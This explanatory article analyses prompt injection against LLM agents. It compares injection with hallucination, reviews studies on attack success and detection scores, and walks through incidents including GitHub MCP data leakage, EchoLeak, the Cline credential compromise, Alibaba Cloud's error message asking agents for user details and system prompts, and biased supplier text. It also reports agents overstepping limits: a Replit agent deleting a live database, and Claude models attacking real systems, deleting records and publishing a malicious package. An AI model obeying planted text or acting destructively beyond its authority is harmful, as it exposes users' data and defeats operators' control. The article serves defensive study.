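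Prompt injection was named by comparison with SQL injection, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post on the centre's website from 8 December 2025, David C explains that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. An LLM processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token, so training and labels can only add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not enforce. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

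Developers who expect a fix for prompt injection may build systems that depend on it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because many websites had adopted databases without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. He recommends treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" and planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

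SQL injection changes the structure of a database command, whereas a compromised agent sends the service a normal, well-formed call. A payment service that used parameterised queries throughout would therefore still issue the refund in Mehta's name.

### How far the compiler analogy holds

Hardy's compiler followed the user's instructions correctly. It received the name BILL in the place reserved for the user's choice of file and wrote the output there, but it had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using. In the Azure DevOps case, the agent needed only the reviewer's authority, which covered every request. Letting it specify whose authority it was using would not have helped, because it was wrong about what the reviewer wanted. It would have named the reviewer, and the service would have accepted that. Lan and colleagues likewise distinguish the older problem of which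 principal the deputy serves (a principal being a party whose authority it can use) from the newer problem of what that principal intended.

Some researchers therefore reserve the term for cases like the salary request, where the agent has access that the user lacks. An agent with a broad service account can fail this way, and checking the employee's own permissions is then a good remedy. Hossen uses the term more widely, for any case where one party supplies the authority, another chooses the target, and nothing checks that the two belong together. This explains well why the service accepts the request but not why the agent makes it, which partly determines the remedy.

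Baig and colleagues call an agent a "stochastic deputy", meaning that it has more authority than the current request needs, chooses how to use that authority by a process that isn't guaranteed to be correct, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Classical remedies assume that the deputy can reliably distinguish instructions from data, which an LLM cannot do.

Testing does not restore the guarantee, because if an agent makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%. This bound is optimistic because an attacker can keep changing the planted text until something works.

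Models differ in how well they judge what the user wants. In another of Hossen's tests, the user authorised access to one account and the page asked for access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did not approve it in any of eight. The GPT-5.5 result is encouraging, but eight runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 31% at the same level of confidence.

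Capabilities still help, though they solve less of the problem than they did for the compiler. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the crucial property "No Designation Without Authority", meaning that a program can refer to a resource only through something that also grants the right to use it. Planted text cannot carry a capability, so it cannot give the agent access to anything new. If Mehta's request for a summary gives the agent only the capabilities to read the open tickets, text planted in a ticket cannot make it issue a refund.

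But the compiler's code always used one capability for the statistics and the other for the debugging output. An agent decides each time which of its capabilities to use, and planted text can influence that decision. Suppose Mehta asks it to refund everyone whose ticket reports a broken lamp. The agent has to read the tickets to find out who qualifies, so it needs to be able to refund any customer who filed one. A customer whose lamp is intact could plant text in their ticket that leads the agent to refund them.

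Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy problem cannot arise under a strict capability discipline. For an agent, that holds only if its capabilities are no broader than what the user wants. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends stating exactly which actions are allowed on which resource. Someone therefore has to work out what the task requires before the model reads any untrusted text. It is easy to list the few permissions needed for a summary, but harder to do so for "Sort out my open tickets", because the user is relying on the agent to find out from the tickets what needs doing.

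## How does a compromised agent differ from one that hallucinates?

Suppose Mehta asks the support agent to refund order 58213 and it refunds order 58231 instead. She has authority to approve both refunds, so the payment service accepts the request, as it would from a compromised agent. But here the agent hallucinated the order number, with no attacker involved. Hallucination and compromise need partly different defences because a hallucination can cause an error anywhere, while an attacker chooses the failure that benefits them most.

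### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Security researchers drew this distinction long before LLM agents existed. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, 1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and authenticate transactions. It observes that most engineers assume the computer is more or less good and the program is probably fairly bad. The paper calls this programming Murphy's computer, after the rule that whatever can go wrong will. But a protocol has to work on a network where an opponent can alter messages at will. Such a network behaves like what the paper calls Satan's computer, which gives "answers which are subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient ...".

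One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its main computers were busy. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine compared it with the PIN the customer typed. This check stopped people who mistyped or guessed a PIN, but nothing tied the PIN to the account. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Ordinary wear would probably never have exposed the flaw, because a damaged strip would hardly ever have produced another customer's account number next to a working PIN.

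Flaws like this can survive for years, even in protocols of two to five messages. Researchers took twelve years to notice one in a protocol by Denning and Sacco, and seventeen to notice one in a protocol that Needham helped design. Anderson and Needham explained that "it is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil". Testers can check for known mistakes, but occasionally someone thinks of a new one.

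An LLM agent's errors can be accidental or chosen by an attacker, depending on what is in its context. Most of the time they are accidental, as when the model hallucinates. When the model obeys instructions planted in a ticket, the same software starts to make errors that the attacker chose. Mellafe Zuvic assumes an adversary who controls content but not code, and places the harness and tools inside the application's trust boundary and the model outside it, as an untrusted reader and planner.

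### How the two failures differ

A hallucinated action comes from the model and its task, as when the model confuses two similar order numbers or tool names. Nobody chose the result, and usually nobody gains from it. In an injection, the attacker decides what should go wrong. Mellafe Zuvic's examples include redirecting a payout, refunding money to the attacker and sending out a secret. A random error could in principle do any of these, but a mistaken account number is very unlikely to belong to a thief.

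Many hallucinated calls also fail visibly, because the agent omits a required argument or makes up an argument name and the service returns an error. An attacker wants a call that works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates, tool-calling format and tool schemas. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A stranger who files a support ticket will probably know much less, but that hardly helps the defender, because the model has the schemas and can work out the call from the attacker's goal.

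A hallucinating agent's mistakes rarely serve a common purpose, even though one mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's record, may affect several later steps. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, by contrast, each step the compromised agent took prepared for the next, from entering the second project to posting the wiki page. Shi and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a harmless command that lists the files in a folder comes before one that deletes them. A check that looks at one step at a time can easily miss what such a sequence is leading to.

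The two also tend to respond differently when a service refuses a call. If the service rejects an invented argument, a hallucinating agent can often read the error message and correct the call. A compromised agent still has the attacker's instructions in its context, so it may look for another tool that achieves the same thing. It may also drop the injected task, since the model samples each later action afresh. Even then, unlike a hallucination, the attack has someone behind it who can learn from the failure and file a better ticket.

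Thousands of organisations may run agents on the same model. If those agents make mistakes on unrelated tasks, the damage is spread over many victims and a long period. But a planted text that works on one agent may well work on the others, and the attacker can send it to all of them at once.

### The same agents, tested on both

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same agents on both kinds of failure. They took recorded runs in which an agent had used its tools correctly and cut them off partway. To some they added a mistaken tool call and its result, as if the agent had hallucinated the call. In others they planted an attack in the last tool's response. The agent then continued the run. They tested nine models, using 200 cases for hallucinations and 200 for attacks.

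These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent:

| What the researchers added | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: wrong tool | 84.2 | 82.3 | |
| Mistake: missing arguments | 75.1 | 72.9 | |
| Mistake: wrong argument name | 76.2 | 72.8 | |
| Mistake: wrong argument value | 74.2 | 71.8 | |
| Attack: steal the user's data | 75.5 | 73.1 | 86.0 |
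| Attack: replace the user's task | 78.2 | 49.4 | 26.0 |
| Attack: change the form of the output | 76.6 | 69.6 | 34.7 |

In the data theft test, the user's request contained invented personal details, and the agent had a function for sending messages. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the details out.

GPT-4o's task completion fell by 2.4 points both when an argument value was wrong and when an attack stole the user's data. An operator who tracked only task completion couldn't tell the two apart, yet in the second case the agent leaked the user's details 86% of the time. The attack that replaced the user's task was much easier to notice, because completion fell by 28.8 points. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose a goal that leaves the user's task intact.

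Larger models recovered better from some mistakes. When the added call had no arguments, completion fell by 5.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 but by only 0.2 points for the 72-billion-parameter version. When the call had a wrong argument value, completion fell by 13.6 and 13.0 points respectively, so size made almost no difference. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tended to trust the result of such a call and carry on, which makes sense because a call with a wrong but valid value returns a normal answer instead of an error.

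Model size had mixed effects on attacks. The larger Qwen model leaked data less often than the smaller one (77.8% against 93.7%) but obeyed planted instructions about the form of its output more often (37.0% against 28.3%). Larger models also obeyed these instructions more often in the other two open model families tested. A proposed explanation is that larger models follow instructions better, including planted ones that resemble a user's. Upgrading to a model that makes fewer mistakes therefore may not make an agent harder to hijack.

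The researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, so the study measures how well agents recover from errors, not how often they make them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones will probably change the percentages more than the difference between the two kinds of failure.

### Rare mistakes and repeated attempts

Some invented numbers show how much difference an attacker's choices make. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and makes a wrong call in 1% of them, and that one wrong call in 1,000 does real damage. The expected number of damaging calls is

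$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.01$$

The operator would have to run about 100,000 tasks to expect a single damaging accident.

Now suppose that each planted ticket has a 1% chance of taking control of the agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 tickets succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. The agent fails 1% of the time in both calculations. But the attacker chooses the damage, so the factor of one in 1,000 disappears. That alone makes a single attempt 1,000 times as likely to do damage as a single ordinary task. The attacker also decides how often to try, and filing a ticket costs almost nothing.

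The figure of 63% depends on the attempts being independent, and real attempts often are not. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one deployment in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt. But 100 attempts against one deployment, picked at random, will succeed at least once with probability

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{100}) \approx 0.10$$

because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a target on which the attack never works. In the extreme case, an agent always responds to a given text in the same way, and sending it 100 times is no better than sending it once. The chance of success then stays at 1%.

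In general, let $p$ be the success rate against a particular deployment, and let $\bar{p}$ be its average over all deployments. For $n$ attempts against one of them,

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n] \leq 1 - (1-\bar{p})^n$$

so variation between deployments can only lower the chance of at least one success against a random target. It also means that successes come in clusters. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on each of 1,000 deployments in the example above will break into nearly all of the 100 vulnerable ones.

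An adaptive attacker, who changes the text after each failure, raises the figure. If the chance of success rises evenly from 1% on the first attempt to 3% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The true chance can therefore be higher or lower than the simple formula gives. Measured success rates for real agents also vary enormously between models and attacks.

### Which safeguards still work

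A schema check would catch the missing and misnamed arguments in the study by Xiong and colleagues, but not a wrong tool or a wrong value of the right type. An injected call normally has valid arguments, so it passes. Developers can write stricter checks, such as allowing refunds only to the card used to pay for the order. That would also hinder an attacker, but it is a rule about who may receive money and would work just as well outside the schema.

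Retries help when errors are random. If the harness asks the model for the same call three times and takes the majority answer, an error that occurs independently in 1% of samples becomes the majority answer only about 0.03% of the time. Voting would also suppress an injection that worked 1% of the time. But voting favours the model's most likely output, and all three samples come from the same poisoned context, so a planted text that works in 80% of samples wins about 90% of the votes. Simple retries can be even worse, because a harness that runs the model again after every timeout gives the planted text another chance to work each time.

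Testing an agent on typical tasks gives a good estimate of how often it makes mistakes, provided that future tasks resemble the test, but attackers write tickets that don't. Developers should add known attacks to the test, though a good score then shows mainly that the agent resists those attacks. Testers can instead assume that the model does whatever the attacker wants, and check what the rest of the system lets through.

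Undo works well for many accidents. If the agent closes the wrong ticket, somebody can reopen it. It also works for some attacks. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, for example, the reviewer could have withdrawn the approval. But nobody can take back a confidential page once the attacker has read it, and an attacker who knows which actions are reversible can choose ones that aren't. Undo also depends on somebody noticing the damage, which an attacker may try to hide.

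### Do confidence scores work under attack?

Another way to catch hallucinations is to measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes a tool call. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens, and the call is then more likely to be wrong. This method might miss an injection, because an agent that copies the attacker's email address from a ticket has the exact text in its context and may write it with low entropy.

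Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested several scores of this kind. They ran three open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Some runs were benign, meaning free of attacks. The others contained one of three kinds of attack, which they call "prompt injection", "system override" and "tool poisoning". They compared four scores:

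- Token entropy is the average entropy over the tokens of the tool call.
- Negative log-probability is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens it wrote.
- Self-consistency measures how much four versions of the same step disagree.
- A hidden-state probe uses the model's activations, just before it writes the call, to predict whether the call will be wrong. They trained the probes only on benign runs.

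They judged each score by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the three models, the results were:

| Condition | Token entropy | Negative log-probability | Self-consistency | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 | 0.695 |
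| Prompt injection | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 | 0.702 |
| System override | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.431 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 | 0.731 |

Token entropy held up under attack. It was slightly higher under prompt injection (0.763) than on benign runs (0.736), and it also rose slightly on the two smaller models. The probe held up under prompt injection too. It fell below chance, to 0.431, only under system override, where it more often than not gave a right action a higher risk score than a wrong one. Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons between the probe and the simpler scores. Six were still significant after they corrected for the number of tests. All six were from this model under system override and favoured the simpler scores.

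This apparently good result for confidence scores doesn't show that they detect successful attacks. An action was labelled wrong if it didn't match the benchmark's reference calls, so an agent that sent money to the attacker would get the same label as one that booked the wrong hotel. A score could therefore do well under injection by flagging ordinary mistakes, even if it missed every call the attacker wanted.

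Suppose, for example, that nine in ten wrong actions were ordinary mistakes, on which the score had an AUROC of 0.80, and that the rest served the attacker, on which it had 0.43. The overall figure would be

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.43 = 0.763$$

which is exactly what token entropy achieved under prompt injection. The split is invented, and the real one could be much better or worse. Only separate labels for successful attacks would settle it.

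Even on benign runs, an AUROC of 0.736 means the score ranks a right action as riskier than a wrong one about a quarter of the time. Bhandari and Lingthep used only stored runs and did not test whether blocking high-scoring calls would stop attacks, or how much useful work it would prevent. They warn against extending their results to the safety of agents in general.

### When attackers exploit hallucinations

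The hallucinations described so far did not involve an attacker. But if a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, an attacker can prepare for it.

The best-known case concerns software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) checked 576,000 code samples from 16 models for packages that did not exist. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models were invented, as were 21.7% of those recommended by open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. Those models are now old, but newer ones still invent packages.

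An attacker can predict some of these names because they recur. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter article on the same work, reports that about 45% of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt. An attacker can register one of these names, put malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it.

An attacker who registers an invented package name also defeats an obvious safeguard. A program can look up each recommended package in the registry and reject any that does not exist. This works well while the invented name is unregistered, but once the attacker registers it, the package passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues call confidence in such checks a "particularly dangerous misconception".

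In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common. The same hallucination can therefore occur in many deployments at once, even across companies, and a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several models.

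It is less clear how much attackers use this opportunity. Churilov's list of invented names was accidentally public for six months. About 1% of those names gained an owner in that time, with no detectable difference from the roughly 1% of unpublished names that did. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed, and someone registered one invented name with malware after the experiment.

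A hallucinated name can also lead an agent to an injection. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular code repositories, and showed that such errors could lead coding assistants to an attacker's instructions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that the researchers were able to run code remotely through popular assistants. Such an incident belongs in both categories because it starts as a hallucination and ends with a compromised agent.

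### Harm with no attacker and no simple mistake

Some harmful actions fit neither category well. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database without any attacker telling it to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, also without anyone having planted instructions. In each test, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

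In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

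Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. On that reading, the incidents resemble hallucinations, because a false belief led to harmful actions. Later experiments made this explanation less convincing. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

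Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to do harm to finish the task. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also regrets making strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote.

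These runs had some of the features that distinguish a compromised agent from one that makes mistakes. The models worked towards a goal for 10 to 34 hours per run, and Mythos 5 looked for another way when something blocked it. A persistent, well-organised series of harmful calls is therefore not proof of an injection, and an investigator still has to find the planted text.

### Limits on authority

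Limiting what an agent can do is an important safeguard that works almost regardless of what causes a harmful call. Shi and colleagues mention "a compromised or hallucinating agent" together because either one keeps its permissions after its judgement has failed. If the support agent has no permission to issue refunds, it cannot issue one by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or out of recklessness. Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

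Least privilege is therefore the strongest argument against drawing a sharp line between hallucination and compromise. But the two risks can still lead an operator to different decisions about which permissions to remove. Let $A$ be the set of calls the agent has permission to make, $D(a)$ the damage from call $a$, and $q(a)$ the chance that the agent makes that call by mistake during a task. The expected damage from accidents, per task, is

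$$\sum_{a \in A} q(a)\,D(a)$$

An attacker whose attempts succeed with probability $s$ can choose the worst call in the set. If each success allows one call, the expected damage per attempt can be as high as

$$s \times \max_{a \in A} D(a)$$

Suppose the agent has a bulk refund tool that could cost the company £50,000, and that it would call this tool by mistake only once in ten million tasks. Accidental calls would then add an expected cost of half a penny per task, so an operator worried only about hallucinations might reasonably keep the tool. But to an attacker with a 1% chance of success, the tool is worth £500 per attempt.

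Removing the tool protects against both prompt injection and hallucination. This supports Anderson and Needham's hope that lessons from defending against deliberate attacks would also help with accidental faults. But it would not have saved Mehta from the refund on order 58231, because an agent that has to be able to refund any order can always refund the wrong one. Preventing that takes ordinary safeguards against mistakes, such as asking Mehta to confirm the order number.

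## What has happened in real products?

Much of the public record comes from researchers who attack accounts they set up themselves, as Manifold Security did with Azure DevOps. These demonstrations show that an attack can work. If the vendor confirms the flaw, that shows customers were exposed to it, but not whether anyone used it against them. Attacks on real users are harder to establish. The Cline case did affect real users, but the evidence is weakest on whether the agent obeyed the planted text.

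### Demonstrations against working products

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents read and change code repositories. The attacker needed only a GitHub account, because anyone with one can open an issue (a bug report or request) in most public repositories. The victim owned a public repository and some private ones, and asked an agent to look at the open issues in the public one. The agent's token gave it access to all of these repositories. After reading an issue the attacker had planted, the agent copied details from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could see them.

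The researchers had created the repositories for the purpose. The server had carried out valid requests, so they did not consider the problem a bug in its code. They thought GitHub could not solve it by patching the server alone, and advised letting an agent work in only one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional mode in which the server withholds text in public repositories if the text's author has no permission to change the code. This mode suits a team whose members mostly talk to each other, but is less useful to a project that wants its agent to deal with bug reports from strangers.

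A finding from June 2026 concerned text planted in error reports sent to Sentry, an error-tracking service. Applications send Sentry a report when something goes wrong, and some developers now have coding agents read the reports and fix the bugs. A web application sends its reports from the visitor's browser, so the key for sending them has to be in code that every visitor can read. Sentry considers this key safe to publish because it only lets its holder submit reports. That was reasonable when people read the reports, but now a stranger who submits one can put text in front of a coding agent, which often has the developer's access to source code and a command line.

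Vendors do not always agree that a successful attack demonstration has revealed a flaw. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a researcher asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page. Text on the page led the agent to run the attacker's code, and the highest success rate was 80%. Anyone who runs a website could plant such text, and unless something confines the agent, the code can do whatever the developer's account can do. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. When a vendor sees nothing to fix, users are left to decide which pages the agent may read and what it may do afterwards.

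### Flaws that vendors confirmed

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching the email, documents and chats they have permission to read. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question about something else, text the attacker had planted in it could lead Copilot to include confidential information in its answer. The application then sent that information to the attacker when it displayed the answer. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

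Copilot's search supplied the private data, and the data leaked through the software that displayed the answer, so the model did not need a tool for sending messages. An operator who looked only at the list of tools might have concluded that Copilot could read data but not send it.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical and listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The company had already fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product had the weakness, but it is not a known breach.

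The catalogue also lists a flaw in Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services, as CVE-2026-10591. Such an entry lets customers check whether they run an affected version, but it does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. Kiro runs on developers' own computers, so a fix protects a developer only once their computer has the new version, whereas Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone at once.

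### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of the coding assistant Cline that installed unwanted software on users' computers. The attacker probably got in through prompt injection.

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on Cline, an open-source project. In December 2025 the maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues and write first replies. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this agent could run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer, on the temporary machine where it worked. On GitHub, it could read the code and write on issues but could not change the code.

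These narrow permissions did not contain the agent, because its machine shared a store of saved files with a job that published test versions of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files to take over the nightly job, which held the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, pointed out in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the credentials for test versions could also publish full releases. When he tried the injection on a copy of the repository, the agent followed the planted instructions every time.

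The following timeline combines Khan's and Cline's accounts with Bargury (2026), *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which draws on a public archive of GitHub activity:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the agent. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately. His later messages bring no fix. |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing planted instructions and closes it about five minutes later. |
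| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly job fails in ways that suggest tampering. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials. |
| 17 February | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 using one of the old credentials. Cline releases a clean version about eight hours later. |

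The order of events fits an injection well. Someone planted instructions, the nightly job began to fail three days later, and ten days after that a stranger claimed to have the credentials. But this evidence is circumstantial. Khan calls the agent the "most obvious path" into the nightly job but says it is unclear whether the attacker took it. Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the credentials but doesn't establish how this one did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. A record of what the agent read and did on 28 January would probably show whether that happened.

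npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepted the unauthorised release. On 9 February Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one kept working. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list this one. A compromise usually ends when the planted text leaves the agent's context, but here the attacker had a token that still worked eight days after Cline removed the agent.

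The new version contained the same program as before, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) put the number of downloads at about 4,000. This figure doesn't measure how many people downloaded it or how many installations succeeded. At least some did succeed, because SC Media reported that Microsoft saw a noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that came from Cline's script.

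Cline called the change benign and said that nobody had accessed user data. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, took it more seriously because OpenClaw runs in the background with broad access to the computer and stays after the user removes Cline. Likhith also mentioned a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script fetched the latest version, so the flaw should not have affected these users. Cline's description of the damage seems fair on the published evidence, but the attacker could have put almost anything in the package.

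The damage could have been much wider, because the nightly job also held the credentials for Cline's code editor extension, and Cline had recently celebrated five million installations. The company did replace those credentials properly on 9 February. It later checked every version of the extension published since December and found no unauthorised ones.

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the npm release 14 minutes after it appeared. A user account had published it without the signed record of origin that came with Cline's earlier releases. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and requires that record for every release. It has said that any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands. In its post-mortem, Cline concludes that the original arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

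### Alibaba Cloud: instructions from the provider itself

In the cases so far, an outsider planted text in a service that someone else ran. In a December 2026 case, the text came from the service provider.

A developer had spent about an hour using an agent to query his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. The queries covered storage, virtual machines, databases and billing. In the night before 1 December, several services stopped giving normal answers. Some of them instead returned an error message of about 7,000 characters, in English, written for the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), it asked the agent to send back:

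- the user's login name on the computer and the email address in his code-management settings
- the computer's public internet address and, if it was a rented cloud machine, the provider, region and machine
- the agent's name and the model it used
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

None of this was necessary to answer a question about storage or billing. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that the last item covers practically the whole system prompt. An operator's instructions can contain confidential business rules, and a list of tools would help an attacker work out what a compromised agent could do. The message warned that the service would reject the agent's requests and offered to let later ones through if the agent complied.

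To find out where the message came from, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that he was connected to a server with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. His computer had no extra certificate that would let someone intercept and rewrite the traffic. The message appeared only when a request carried exactly the same identification as the official tool's requests, even if it had no access key. These checks suggested that the message came from Alibaba Cloud itself and not from an altered copy of the tool, but they were all run on one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

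The company's customer service then confirmed this in a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The measure was meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and the company said it would use the information only for security. It also said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer return them as prompts.

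The company blamed a high rate of requests, but a single request triggered the message in the developer's tests. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace connected with his set-up. Alibaba Cloud has not published a security notice, and Cornelißen found no confirmation that the promised change was in place.

James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. His AI testing tool had received it from the website of a company that invited researchers to test its systems privately. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two cases, but Kettle's experience suggests that some site owners already use planted instructions to defend against unwanted agents.

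Alibaba Cloud's message was a confirmed attempt on a live service, but no agent is known to have complied with it. The developer supplied none of the information and never contacted the address in the message. The company has not said whether it received data from anyone else.

Alibaba Cloud was entitled to refuse the developer's requests or ask him for more information, but it had no authority to direct his agent to read his files and settings. Text from a trusted supplier is still untrusted content. The developer had chosen to use the service and his agent was connected to the real company, but neither fact made the contents of an error message an instruction from him.

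Operators often limit an agent to a list of approved internet addresses, but this does not stop an attacker who can receive data at one of them. Cornelißen points out that approving Alibaba Cloud's whole domain would not have helped, because the message told the agent to send the data to an address on that domain. Labelling tool output as untrusted may not be enough either. In ARTEX, a security-testing framework he cites, the model carried out an injected command despite such labels.

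### Suppliers with something to sell

A supplier may also want to influence what the agent recommends. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies agents that help users choose between products and services. The attacker is a provider that can write only the text accompanying its own product. It cannot change the product's published facts, see the user's private information or give the agent new permissions.

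The provider does not need to know anything about the user, because the agent fills in the personal details. The planted text contains three general instructions for the agent: keep the provider's product in focus, connect it to information the agent has about the user, and offer to help with the next steps, such as preparing a setup checklist. Every claim in the agent's recommendation may be true, and the user still makes the final decision.

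Wang and colleagues tested this on 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty. In each, the user had three invented options, and the provider's option met the user's basic requirements. It was better than the others in a third of the combinations, roughly comparable in another third, and weaker on quality and cost in the rest. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models played the users. The researchers ran every combination once with neutral text from the provider and once with the planted instructions.

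In all three agent environments tested, the planted instructions made users more likely to choose the provider's option, and this held for all six user models. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. The first is equivalent to about 111 more choices out of 144.

Even the weaker product must often have won there. An increase of 77.4 points means that users chose the provider's option at least 77.4% of the time under attack. Let $f$, $c$ and $w$ be the rates at which they chose it when it was better, comparable and weaker. The three groups were the same size, so

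$$\frac{f + c + w}{3} \geq 0.774$$

Neither $f$ nor $c$ can exceed 1, so $w$ is at least $3 \times 0.774 - 2 = 0.322$. Users therefore chose the provider's option in at least 32% of the cases where it was weaker, and more if they ever rejected it in the other cases.

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found that correctly matching the product to the user had more effect than adding detail to the proposal. This makes the attack hard to detect, because good personal advice matches products to the user too. They also tested longer conversations, in which the agent could adapt its arguments when the user hesitated or objected. The provider's goal sometimes kept shaping the agent's replies even when the user never agreed to it.

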